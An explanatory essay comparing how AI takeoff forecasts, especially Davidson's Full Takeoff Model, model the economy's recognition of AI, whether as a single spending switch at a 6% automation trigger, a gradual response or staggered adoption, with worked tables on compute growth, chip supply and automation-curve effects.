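# How AI takeoff models represent economic recognition of AI: a single switch, a gradual response or a staggered one

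## What does it mean for the economy to "recognise" AI, and why must a model decide how it happens?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest part of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. Forecasters want to know how long takeoff will last, which depends largely on money, because AI improves faster when someone pays for more chips and researchers. Recognition is the process by which the people who control that money come to act on what AI could be worth. Some models assume it happens on one date for the whole world. Others have spending rise with AI's usefulness, or have different spenders recognise AI's value at different times.

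The best known of these models is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Tom Davidson developed at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the research group Epoch AI programmed. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) called recognition "wake-up". Wake-up means a change in behaviour, although the word suggests a change of opinion. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledged that governments, chip makers and investors already knew AI was strategically important, but he argued that they were spending as if it mattered far less than it does.

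### Effective compute and the arithmetic of growth

To train an AI model, a developer runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so Davidson measures a training run by its effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run in the world,

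effective compute = algorithm quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

When quantities are multiplied together, the growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates, provided the rates are instantaneous. An instantaneous rate *g* means growth by a factor of *e*^*g* in a year, so 50% means a factor of *e*^0.5, or 1.65, rather than 1.5. In Davidson's example, dollars grow at 30% and the other two terms at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110% and triples every year. Ordinary annual percentages do not add in this way. Over one year the same three terms rise by 35%, 49% and 49%, which sum to 133%, but effective compute rises by 200%.

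An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. At 110%, effective compute gains about half an order of magnitude a year.

That speed matters because Davidson defines takeoff duration as the number of years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they gave them priority, and that there are enough chips to replace the workers. The definition covers what AI could do, even if firms have not yet adopted it. Davidson's best guess is that the stronger AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the weaker, a distance of four orders of magnitude. Dividing that distance by the average speed gives a rough duration, which is eight years at half an order of magnitude a year. In the FTM, AI also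 speeds up the research, and Davidson's median falls to about three years.

Much of the current speed of AI progress comes from rising spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these imply 5.2-fold yearly growth in training computation, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI reports, although the figures cover different periods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, each about three- or fourfold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), is based on the price of running models rather than training them, so it is at best a proxy for progress in training efficiency.

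If we use the threefold figure, effective compute is growing about fifteenfold a year. That is a continuous growth rate of 275% a year, of which growth in spending contributes 125 percentage points. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow only about 4.5-fold a year, and would take a little over six years to grow by four orders of magnitude instead of a little over three.

Even that understates the role of money, since research costs money too. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of accumulated spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of computation per dollar. The return for software is lower, at about 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality.

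A reviewer quoted in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubted that the terms simply multiply. The reviewer compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for language, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, but the identity requires a fixed multiple. The reviewer estimated that, between the largest runs of 2022 and the run Davidson thought full automation would take, the simple product would understate the gain from this change of design by a factor of about 150. If this holds generally, money and algorithms reinforce each other, and the sum of growth rates gives too slow a takeoff. But the evidence comes mostly from one change of architecture, and the plain sum is good enough for comparing spending paths.

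The dollar term has two parts, world spending on computation and the share of the world's computation that goes into the largest run. The share can change much faster than the total because it doesn't require building new chip factories first. Headroom is how far the largest run could still grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. Davidson supposed that a single run might use at most a tenth of a year's worth of the world's computation, for instance 30% of all chips for four months. The largest known run of mid-2022 was three to four orders of magnitude below that ceiling, and he expected the headroom to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030. He imagined one large buyer taking most of a leading chip company's output for a year and making the largest run a hundred times bigger, which would cover half the distance from 20% to full automation in one step.

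### The gap between AI's value and AI's funding

The idea of recognition starts from a mismatch between AI's potential value and the investment in it. When Davidson wrote, world output was roughly $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so AI that could do 20% of their work would be worth something like $10 trillion a year. He believed that systems short of full automation could add tens of trillions. In 2022, the market for AI chips was probably about $20 billion, and he guessed that salaries for advanced AI software came to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Davidson inferred that spending would speed up once the relevant people saw the gap between tens of billions invested and tens of trillions in potential value. This would happen at the latest when AI was actually producing that much value, but he thought it would probably come much earlier, prompted by impressive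 demonstrations.

This inference is weaker than the size of the mismatch suggests. Investors may capture little of AI's value to the world, because competition may pass most of the gain to customers, and the gain may be decades away. Suppose an investor expects AI companies to keep 5% of a $10 trillion annual benefit, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of that benefit materialising. The expected return is $50 billion a year, before any discount for waiting. Someone who fully understood AI's potential could then reasonably invest only tens of billions. Better odds or a larger share of the gains would justify more spending, and neither has to come all at once.

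Economists can also infer firms' beliefs from their spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the capital spending of five large firms, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026. Assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, they infer that these firms expect a boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This approach treats firms as already acting on what they believe, so it needs no later moment of recognition. Davidson's approach needs a period in which firms spend less than the facts about AI would justify. The low figure for 2022 could mean that firms had not noticed AI's potential or that they doubted it, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

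A modeller must decide how recognition happens because a simulation needs a spending figure for every year. More spending produces more capable AI, and people spend more as AI becomes more capable, so the rule linking capability to spending affects all later results. Epoch AI built its 2025 growth model GATE around a similar loop, in which investment pays for the computation that trains and runs better AI. GATE sets the level of investment through a calculation about future welfare. Davidson did not model incentives to invest. He assumed one pace of spending growth before wake-up and another after it, and called these assumptions "hacky". He tied the change to a level of AI capability. His best guess for that level was AI that could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

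### Four shapes for a spending path

"The world wakes up to AI" could describe several spending curves. Suppose AI spending starts at $100 billion a year and grows at a continuously compounded 20% a year. Without recognition, it reaches $272 billion in year 5 and $739 billion in year 10. Recognition could alter that path in four ways.

- **One-time jump.** Spending doubles overnight in year 5 and then goes on growing at 20%. The level breaks, and the growth rate is the same before and after.
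- **Single switch.** In year 5 the growth rate goes from 20% to 50%. The level does not break: spending is $272 billion just before the switch and $272 billion just after it.
- **Gradual response.** The growth rate climbs by three percentage points a year, from 20% at the start to 50% in year 10. No date stands out.
- **Staggered recognition.** Three equal spenders each switch from 20% to 50%, one in year 3, one in year 5 and one in year 7.

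| Spending, $ billions a year | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 5 (after any change) | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | 100 | 223 | 272 | 332 | 739 |
| One-time jump | 100 | 223 | 544 | 664 | 1,478 |
| Single switch | 100 | 223 | 272 | 448 | 3,311 |
| Gradual response | 100 | 283 | 396 | 570 | 3,311 |
| Staggered recognition | 100 | 249 | 346 | 532 | 3,721 |

The dispute about Davidson's model concerns the single switch. In the FTM, "wake-up" raises the growth rate of spending rather than causing a one-time jump in its level. A month after the switch in this example, spending is only 2.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. After a year it is 35% higher, and after about two years and four months it is double what it would have been on the old path. From then on, it stays above the level the one-time jump would have produced. A single switch would therefore appear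 in real data as a change in the growth rate, which takes several years of figures to establish, and one big year for investment is poor evidence of it.

In the table, the gradual response and the single switch start and end at the same levels, and both are growing at 50% in year 10. Between those endpoints, the gradual path is up to 45% higher. A model with a switch can therefore match the endpoints of a gradual process and still be wrong about when the money arrives. The staggered path ends highest because the earliest spender's spending has the most time to compound, although the average switching date is still year 5.

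Davidson worried that leaving out a jump in spending made his forecast too cautious. Progress in hardware depends on accumulated research spending, and when annual spending starts to grow faster, the accumulated total takes years to follow. A sudden extra sum would shorten that delay. But he also doubted that the research sector could use so much new money well at once.

### Whose recognition counts

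Davidson's "key actors" were the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. A fuller list would include the investors and companies that pay for AI development. Private investors buy stakes in AI developers, often long before the developers make a profit. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide how large a training run to attempt. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both developers mostly rent their chips from large cloud companies, which buy the hardware and install it in data centres. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

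The chip makers that supply them must decide on new factories two to five years before the chips come out. Lenders matter more as budgets outgrow profits. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending by the cloud companies leading the construction equals most of their operating profits. Governments and militaries can fund research or buy computing power themselves, for security reasons that need not show up in anyone's revenue.

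Much of this is a chain of payments in which the same dollar changes hands several times. An investor's money becomes a developer's cloud bill, then a cloud company's order for chips, then a chip maker's sale, so adding these up counts the dollar four times. The investors and companies in the chain also control different parts of the identity. A developer who recognises AI's value early can immediately claim a larger share of existing chips, but the total number of chips can't rise until chip makers produce more.

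Epoch AI's report gives an idea of how long a developer can keep growing faster than the chip supply. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. That share covers research and customers as well as training, so it is a looser measure than the headroom of a single run. If the two leading developers together hold 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Davidson's single switch produces a similar sequence: after wake-up, the largest run's share of the world's chips rises quickly until it reaches a cap, and then the run's budget grows only as fast as worldwide spending on computation. The single switch leaves out any difference in starting dates, because developers and chip makers both change pace on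 the same day.

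## How does the single-switch model work, and where does it mislead?

In the FTM, wake-up depends on the share of the economy's mental work that AI could do. Once that share reaches the 6% trigger that Davidson chose, several AI budgets start growing faster at the same time, and each keeps its new growth rate until it reaches a ceiling.

Workers worldwide earned roughly $50 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, so 6% of their tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Analysts then valued the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, which he took as a sign that AI could not yet automate even 1% of tasks. But the trigger is based on the work AI could take over, so wake-up can come before AI revenue reaches $3 trillion or AI replaces any workers.

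### One pass through the simulation

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the economy as three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. One covers goods and services, one hardware research and one software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. The simulation moves forward in small time steps, and each step goes roughly like this:

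1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Look up that number on the automation curve, which gives the effective compute a training run needs before AI can perform each share of tasks.
3. Check that the world has enough chips to run AI in place of the workers. Davidson found that this rarely held automation back.
4. Compare the automated share with 6%.
5. Apply the slower growth rates if the share is below 6%, and the faster ones if it is not.
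6. Calculate the new levels of output, chips and algorithms, and start again.

If *f*(*t*) is the share of tasks that AI could readily automate at time *t*, Davidson's rule amounts to

*w*(*t*) = 1 if *f*(*t*) ≥ 0.06, and 0 otherwise,

growth rate of each budget = rate before + *w*(*t*) × (rate after − rate before).

The same *w*(*t*) governs every budget, so they all change pace in the same step. The rule does not depend on profits, interest rates or the plans of rival companies.

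### What changes at wake-up

The rates below are continuously compounded, as in the arithmetic of effective compute.

| Budget | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to hardware research | about 4% | about 17% |
| Labour in software research | about 20% | about 25% |
| World spending on computation | about 20% (implied) | about 22% |
| Largest run's share of the world's computation | flat from 2030 | 72% to 110% |

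The "implied" figure comes from Davidson's forecast in *Takeoff speeds report* that spending on the relevant kind of chip would grow about fivefold between 2022 and 2030. That is 20% a year, so wake-up hardly changes the growth of the world's chip supply.

Software research also changes little. Research labour grows five percentage points faster, which eventually adds about six points to the growth of effective compute, at 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality per doubling of accumulated research. The change in hardware research is large but takes years to produce better chips. Nearly all of the acceleration soon after wake-up therefore comes from the last row of the table, so the switch is mostly a rule about how quickly one developer can take over existing chips. That row supplies about nine-tenths of the initial acceleration if the share grows at 72%, and slightly more at 110%.

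How much wake-up changes the growth of spending depends on when it happens. Davidson expected the budget of the largest training run to grow about 400-fold by 2030 without any wake-up, or 75% a year, compared with about 97% a year after wake-up. A wake-up in the 2020s would therefore speed up growth only modestly, while one in the late 2030s would follow years in which the largest run had grown no faster than the world's supply of computation.

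Ceilings eventually stop the growth. World spending on computation can rise to 10% of world output, which was close to $10 trillion a year. Davidson started from what he took to be the share of output that goes to wages, 60%, and cut it heavily to allow for the other costs of running AI and the chance that AI labour would be cheaper. The largest run can use up to a tenth of the world's computation, so its spending ceiling is 1% of world output. For hardware research, the full report sets a ceiling of 3% of world output, or $2.5 trillion. That is 35 times the $70 billion the industry was spending, enough for about 20 years of growth at 17%. Davidson's summary puts this ceiling at 1%, enough for about 15 years. The difference hardly matters in a takeoff of a few years, and he noted that simulations usually reach full automation before computation takes 10% of world output. Only the ceiling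 on the largest run's share of computation is likely to be reached early.

The switch also loses importance as AI improves. AI that automates research adds to growth directly, and a bigger economy spends more on chips. If automation raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four points faster. So the FTM already contains one gradual response, through economic growth. Using a simplified version of the model, Davidson estimated that automation contributes more than rising human investment to hardware and software progress once AI can do about 25% of tasks, and to the number of chips once it can do about 45%. The growth rates in the table matter most between the 6% trigger and those levels.

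### How fast can one run take over the world's chips?

Davidson's published figures are inconsistent for the most important rate, the growth of the largest run's share of computation. His summary says this share rises about threefold a year and gives the growth rate as 72%. With continuous compounding, a 72% rate only about doubles the share in a year (*e*^0.72 is 2.05), and a threefold rise needs 110%. *Takeoff speeds report* gives 75% in two places and 110% in a third.

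Davidson based the 110% on past growth in the share of AI chips used in the largest run, which he estimated at about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018. He expected further growth to be harder, because engineers would have to make a single run work efficiently across far more chips, and manufacturers would have to switch production to chips designed for AI. He guessed that the share would grow tenfold every two years or so, which is about 110% a year. He thought a hundredfold increase in one year or a tenfold increase over four years was also conceivable.

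His totals use the lower figure. The 97% growth in the largest run's budget is the sum of 22% and 75%. He also wrote that effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 once the share stopped rising. The difference of 0.3 corresponds to a rate of about 69%, which is close to 72% and 75% but far from 110%.

A tenfold increase in the share takes 2.1 years at 110% and 3.1 years at 75%. That one-year difference is large when the median takeoff lasts three years. Users can also change this rate, since the instructions for the public code of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* (FTM) include copying a spreadsheet of inputs and entering their own parameters. Reports of FTM results should therefore state the rate used.

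### Why chip supply makes a switch plausible

Davidson defends the rates after wake-up mainly by arguing that the world's computation would then depend on how fast companies could design and manufacture better chips, and much less on how much buyers were willing to pay. So he looked for industries that had expanded about as fast as they could.

Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, grew at 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% from 2019 to 2021. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45%, but munitions are simpler than chips, and governments could convert existing factories to make them. A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories could double in that time, it would grow at 14% to 35% a year. Davidson drew a rough range from each of these comparisons, averaged the midpoints and got 22%. He said he would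 be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%.

Skilled people are the scarce resource in hardware research. American spending on space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a small base, and defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962. More recently, research spending grew 19% a year at the chip designer Nvidia and 17% at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Davidson chose 17%, assuming the field could recruit from finance, physics and materials science. These are loose analogies, and he called his estimates "wild guesses".

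A single switch can be a reasonable simplification when supply limits growth. Suppose the number of chips that buyers want is growing at 10% a year, and this growth rate rises by three points every year. Factories can raise output by at most 22% a year. After four years, buyers want faster growth than factories can deliver, and from then on output grows at 22% however much more buyers want. A model that switches to 22% growth describes that later period well, even though nobody's opinion changed suddenly, but it misses the four years of build-up.

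Chip supply might explain how fast spending grows once demand exceeds what factories can produce, but it can't explain the date, because it gives no reason for this to happen when AI can do 6% of tasks instead of 2% or 12%. It also doesn't explain the largest run's share of existing chips, which accounts for most of the early acceleration. Engineering problems and competition from other chip users limit that share.

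To keep the model simple, Davidson used dollars spent on computation as a stand-in for the number of chips, and ignored the rise in prices that a surge of demand would cause. Any test of the model against real spending therefore has to remove price changes first. Suppose the number of chips grows at a continuously compounded rate of 22%, or 25% over a full year, while their price rises by 50%. Buyers then spend 87% more. Compared with that increase, the FTM's 22% would look badly wrong, even though its forecast for chips was exactly right.

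### Many actors, two sources of money, one date

In the FTM, the governments, technology leaders and militaries on Davidson's list of key actors all wake up to AI in the same time step, although they have different reasons to spend and their budgets move at different speeds. A company wants a return, whereas a military may pay for a capability because a rival might get it first. A legislature may take a year to approve spending that a chief executive can order in a week.

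*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* includes a chart of the years in which people might wake up. The chart shows a wide spread because the simulation was run thousands of times with different inputs. Each run has exactly one wake-up date, so the spread represents a forecaster's uncertainty about that date, though it is easy to misread as some actors moving before others. In runs where software spending grows quickly, hardware spending tends to as well, but the two budgets still start growing together in every run.

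Davidson suggested that the extra money might come from AI companies reinvesting what they earn from their products, or from outside investors, whom impressive demonstrations could attract. He modelled neither source, and estimated the overall growth of investment directly.

The two routes would probably produce different spending curves. A company that reinvests its revenue will raise its budget gradually as it gains customers. A demonstration can persuade many investors in the same month, before the product has earned anything, so the second route is much more like a switch. But it fits poorly with a trigger defined by economically useful work, because a system can astonish people while automating very little. Davidson's 6% figure tied wake-up to what AI could do for the economy, which is easier to simulate than astonishment but may come years later.

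### Who would pay for the larger runs?

Davidson called the FTM's omission of profit incentives a significant weakness when a reader asked about it. He said takeoff might be slower if AI companies struggled to capture the value they created, because they might then be unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion, even after many actors had woken up to AI's economic potential.

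The single-switch model produces the same spending whether customers have adopted a tenth of AI's possible uses or all of them, but low adoption could leave AI companies short of money within two years. At the model's growth rate of 97% a year, the cost of a $5 billion run rises to $13 billion after one year, $35 billion after two and $92 billion after three. At the 6% trigger, AI could do about $3 trillion of work a year. If AI companies keep 5% of that value, they take in $15 billion a year at one-tenth adoption. That would pay for the run in the first year, before any other costs, but less than half of it in the second. With full adoption, they would take in $150 billion a year and could afford all three runs.

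Investors pay for expected profits, so a company can spend before revenue arrives, and young technology companies often spend far more than they earn. The spending path then depends on how long investors will wait and what they expect at the end, but the FTM models neither. Davidson's supply argument helps only with the world total, where factories may well be the limit. A single developer trying to multiply its share of the world's chips could easily be limited more by finance. *GATE* (2025) also doesn't require companies to turn a profit, because a benevolent planner chooses the level of investment.

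### A faster growth rate or a sudden jump?

Davidson worries about leaving out a one-time jump in spending because accumulated hardware research responds slowly when the annual budget starts to grow faster. The table illustrates this delay, assuming that annual research spending and accumulated research both grow at 5% a year before wake-up, so that each year's spending equals 5% of the accumulated total. At wake-up, annual spending starts to grow at 17% a year. The table shows how fast accumulated research then grows, with and without an immediate doubling of the annual budget.

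| Years after wake-up | No wake-up | Faster growth only | Faster growth and a doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 8 | 5% | 11% | 14% |

With the growth switch alone, accumulated research takes almost eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%, which agrees with Davidson's calculation. A doubled budget reaches that rate immediately.

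Davidson estimates that computation per dollar doubles 5.2 times for each doubling of accumulated research. At that rate, chips improve 2.2-fold over three years without wake-up, 2.5-fold with the growth switch, and 5.6-fold with both the switch and the doubled budget. So in a three-year takeoff the growth switch barely affects hardware, and the jump in budget that Davidson's model omits could matter much more than the switch it includes.

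The 5.6-fold figure is too high, though, because two teams working on the same problem do not learn twice as much as one. The full model includes a penalty for this. Davidson doubted that the field could absorb the money, but he also pointed to research on Covid-19. The number of papers about it grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, although from a tiny base and with many authors who were new to the subject.

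The plausibility of a sudden jump depends partly on what counts as hardware research. The FTM starts from about $80 billion a year, roughly the research budget of the whole semiconductor industry. Doubling that overnight would require tens of thousands more engineers than exist. Research on AI chips cost perhaps a few billion dollars, and a handful of companies could double it by moving staff from other projects. Davidson thought AI-chip research was the more relevant category over short periods, when engineers can still adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and that the broader category was more relevant over long periods. He therefore expected the FTM's hardware progress to be too slow at first and too fast later. A sudden jump in AI-chip research would make the FTM's early underestimate larger.

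### A switch with no way back

In the FTM, the largest training run keeps growing, so the share of tasks that AI can do never falls. Once that share passes 6%, the condition stays true and the faster growth rates continue until they reach a ceiling, so the simulation never has an investment bust.

Real investors can change their minds. AI might take over a set of easy tasks and then stall, for example because developers lack the high-quality data needed for harder ones. Investors who had paid for rapid progress could then cut back, even though AI had lost none of its abilities. In the previous section's illustrative economy, spending growth switches from 20% to 50% in year 5, and spending reaches $3,311 billion in year 10. If investors lose confidence in year 7 and growth returns to 20%, spending in year 10 is only $1,347 billion, or 59% lower. Spending still grows every year in this example,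 and a bust in which it fell would reduce the year-10 figure further.

Davidson could answer that AI stays useful when AI companies' share prices fall, so spending would recover. This is a fair point about the long run but a weaker one for a forecast of takeoff duration, because a two-year pause is a large part of a three-year takeoff. His 6% trigger is especially vulnerable to such a pause because it comes early, when AI still can't do 94% of tasks and nobody knows how hard they will be to automate.

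We can't learn much about the switch from past data either. The outside reviewer quoted in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* complained that nobody had validated the FTM, and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. That would be worth doing, but AI was well below 6% throughout those years, so the switch would have stayed off and the exercise would test only the slower growth rates.

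Davidson tested how much the results changed when he varied each input between a cautious and an aggressive value. Neither the trigger nor the growth rates after wake-up are among the seven inputs he found most important for takeoff speed, which is some reassurance if 6% should have been 4% or 10%. But Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this kind of analysis as superficial, and varying the number does not change the form of the rule. Every run still has a single switch that applies to everyone and cannot be reversed.

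### Why harder tasks can bring wake-up forward

One critic found, by reading the FTM's code, that wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier if the hardest tasks are assumed to be much harder to automate and the easier ones are left unchanged. We would expect that change to delay full automation but not to affect when wake-up happens.

The cause is the automation curve. A user sets the effective compute needed for full automation, and the gap between that and the amount needed for 20% automation. The code fills in the rest of the curve from these two numbers. If *T* is the requirement for full automation and *G* is the gap, both in orders of magnitude, the requirements are:

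| Share of tasks AI can do | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 100% | *T* |
| 50% | *T* − 4*G*/7 |
| 20% | *T* − *G* |
| 10% | *T* − 8.5*G*/7 |
| 5% | *T* − 9.5*G*/7 |
| 0% | *T* − 10.5*G*/7 |

The code interpolates linearly between these points. The 6% trigger is a fifth of the way from 5% to 10%, so its requirement is *T* − 9.3*G*/7.

Davidson's best guesses are *T* = 36 and *G* = 4, which means that full automation takes 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and 20% automation takes 10^32. Now make full automation a thousand times harder, so that *T* = 39. To keep the 20% point at 10^32, we also have to widen the gap to *G* = 7. The requirements become:

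| Share of tasks AI can do | Best guess | Full automation 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 |

Widening the gap stretches the curve in both directions from the 20% point. This makes the hard tasks harder, as intended, but it also makes the easy tasks easier, so the training run that triggers wake-up needs only about a tenth as much effective compute as before. Investment then speeds up sooner, only because of how the curve is coded.

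It also works in reverse. If a clever trick in how AI reasons were enough to take it from 20% of tasks to all of them, the gap would almost disappear. With the 20% point still at 10^32, the wake-up requirement would rise from 10^30.7 to nearly 10^32, a factor of about 20. The model would then put wake-up three years later, even though the tasks that were supposed to cause it had not changed.

The critic rewrote the lower part of the curve so that every point below 20% stayed a fixed distance from the 20% point. With that change, wake-up did not move in either story. When full automation was a thousand times harder, takeoff lasted about 8.6 years with the original curve and 11 years with the new one. In the clever-trick story, it lasted a little over nine months with the original curve and only about a month longer with the new one.

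Davidson replies that the two parts of the curve should be related, so if the tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below 20% are probably closer together too. This is reasonable when the evidence concerns tasks in general, such as a finding that AI's abilities usually arrive in quick succession, but it doesn't help when the evidence is only about the hardest tasks. For example, if we learn that long scientific projects need a new and expensive kind of training, we still know no more about how easily AI can process invoices.

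The original curve also conflicts with Davidson's expectations. He thought that the distance from about 1% to 20% automation was at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to full automation. But when the gap from 20% to full automation is four orders of magnitude, the curve puts only 1.9 between 1% and 20%. Stretching that lower part to four would cut the effective compute needed for wake-up by a factor of about 30. Convenience most likely explains the mismatch, since one formula with two inputs is easier to use than a curve with a separate setting for every stretch.

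A modeller can keep the single switch and fix this by directly setting the compute needed for wake-up. A gradual response based on the same faulty curve for AI's value would also be wrong, but spending would begin only a little too early or too late at each level of ability. With a single switch, an error at one point on the curve shifts the whole acceleration in investment by years.

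## How do models make spending respond continuously to AI's value?

A simulation without a trigger needs another rule to set AI spending each year. Spending can depend on the date, AI's past earnings, or a calculation of AI's future value. A modeller who picks a rule also assumes something about what the people paying for AI know.

### Spending on a timetable

Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, forecasts when a developer could afford a training run large enough to produce AI that transforms the economy. Cotra estimated how much computation this would take from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. In the report, spending on the largest run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows with the economy at 3% a year:

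spending in year *t* = the smaller of *S* × 2^(*t*/2.5) and 1% of US GDP in year *t*,

where *S* is the starting budget. Suppose the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025, when US GDP was about $30.5 trillion. Spending would grow by 32% a year and meet the ceiling around 2048, at roughly $600 billion. So this smooth path has a break in it too, but the break is a slowdown, and it comes from what a country can afford. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training costs, the same budget would reach the ceiling in under five years.

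In Cotra's Bio Anchors model, spending depends only on the date and the size of the economy. If AI took over half of all office work in 2030, the budget for 2031 would be the same as if it had taken over none, and disappointing results would never reduce it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Bio Anchors gave a median date of 2050, and the FTM and GATE later adopted its method for estimating the training requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research.

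More recent forecasts also fix the path in advance, but they start from chips. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplied the computing figures for AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates AI research within about two years. Dean measures the world's stock of AI chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024, and forecasts growth from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. For the production figure, Dean expects capacity in two bottlenecks, fast memory and the packaging that joins it to processors, to double each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because the chips are getting harder to make. These chip forecasts imply spending on AI data centres of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion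 in 2027.

A forecast like this assumes that buyers will pay for all the chips factories can deliver, so it treats economic recognition of AI as complete from the start. Revenue mainly affects who gets the chips. For example, Meta's share of the world's stock of chips falls from 12% to 9% because Dean expects its AI models to earn too little to justify building as fast as its rivals. The leading developer's share grows 1.5-fold a year, so its total computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. The assumption that this share will rise has held up so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading developers are adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole.

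After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. With continuous compounding that is 22%, the growth rate Davidson chose for the world's computation after wake-up. The two forecasters agree on what chip factories can sustain, but growth rises to that rate in the FTM and falls to it in Dean's forecast, when factories can no longer keep up with an existing boom. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's, has the growth of world AI computing power falling from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and describes it as in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work.

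A modeller can also use a company's own spending plans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines OpenAI's spending on computation since 2018 with the company's projections to estimate how much a slowdown would delay progress. These projections reflect what a real spender intends, but a company that is raising money has reasons to project fast growth, and it may fail to raise the money. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* extends current investment trends to 2030 and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from them. Because the extrapolation doesn't model investors' decisions, estimating the effect of such a change requires a separate projection.

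### Paying for AI out of what AI earns

A company that reinvests its revenue does not need a timetable. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds a growth equation on this idea. Let *x* be what AI systems produce in a year and *f* the resources that people devote to improving AI, both as fractions of world output. While AI can't do the work of improving AI, progress depends only on *f*:

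*dx*/*dt* = *r* × *f*^(1+*B*).

Once AI can do all of that work, its own output joins the effort:

*dx*/*dt* = *r* × (*f* + *x*)^(1+*B*).

The constant *r* sets the speed. A positive *B* means that doubling the effort more than doubles the gain. The essay takes *B* to be about 0.5, based on researcher David Roodman's fit to the history of world output. It estimates *r* ≈ 3 from AI software revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, against investment of about $100 billion.

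A smooth version joins the two equations with a number *ρ*, which rises from 0 to 1 as AI takes over the work:

*dx*/*dt* = *r* × (*f* + *x*)^(*ρ*(1+*B*)) × *f*^((1−*ρ*)(1+*B*)).

To see when growth accelerates, hold *f* and *ρ* fixed and divide both sides by *x*, which gives the growth rate of AI output. That rate rises with *x* only if

*x*/(*f* + *x*) > 1/(*ρ*(1+*B*)).

The left side is the share of total funding that AI itself provides, so it can't exceed one. With *B* = 0.5, growth can therefore accelerate only if *ρ* is above two-thirds. Even when *ρ* = 1, AI has to provide more than two-thirds of the funding, so it must produce over twice as much as people put in. The table gives growth rates for outside funding of $100 billion a year and world output of $100 trillion.

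| AI output, $ billions a year | Growth rate if *ρ* = 0.5 | Growth rate if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 35% |
| 100 | 16% | 27% |
| 200 | 11% | 25% |
| 400 | 8% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 96% |

In the right-hand column, growth slows until AI output reaches $200 billion, then picks up. Growth slows in both columns in the early years, so an observer could not tell from AI's output in those years which economy they were in. The equation assumes that AI companies reinvest everything. If they reinvested half, the turning point would be $400 billion.

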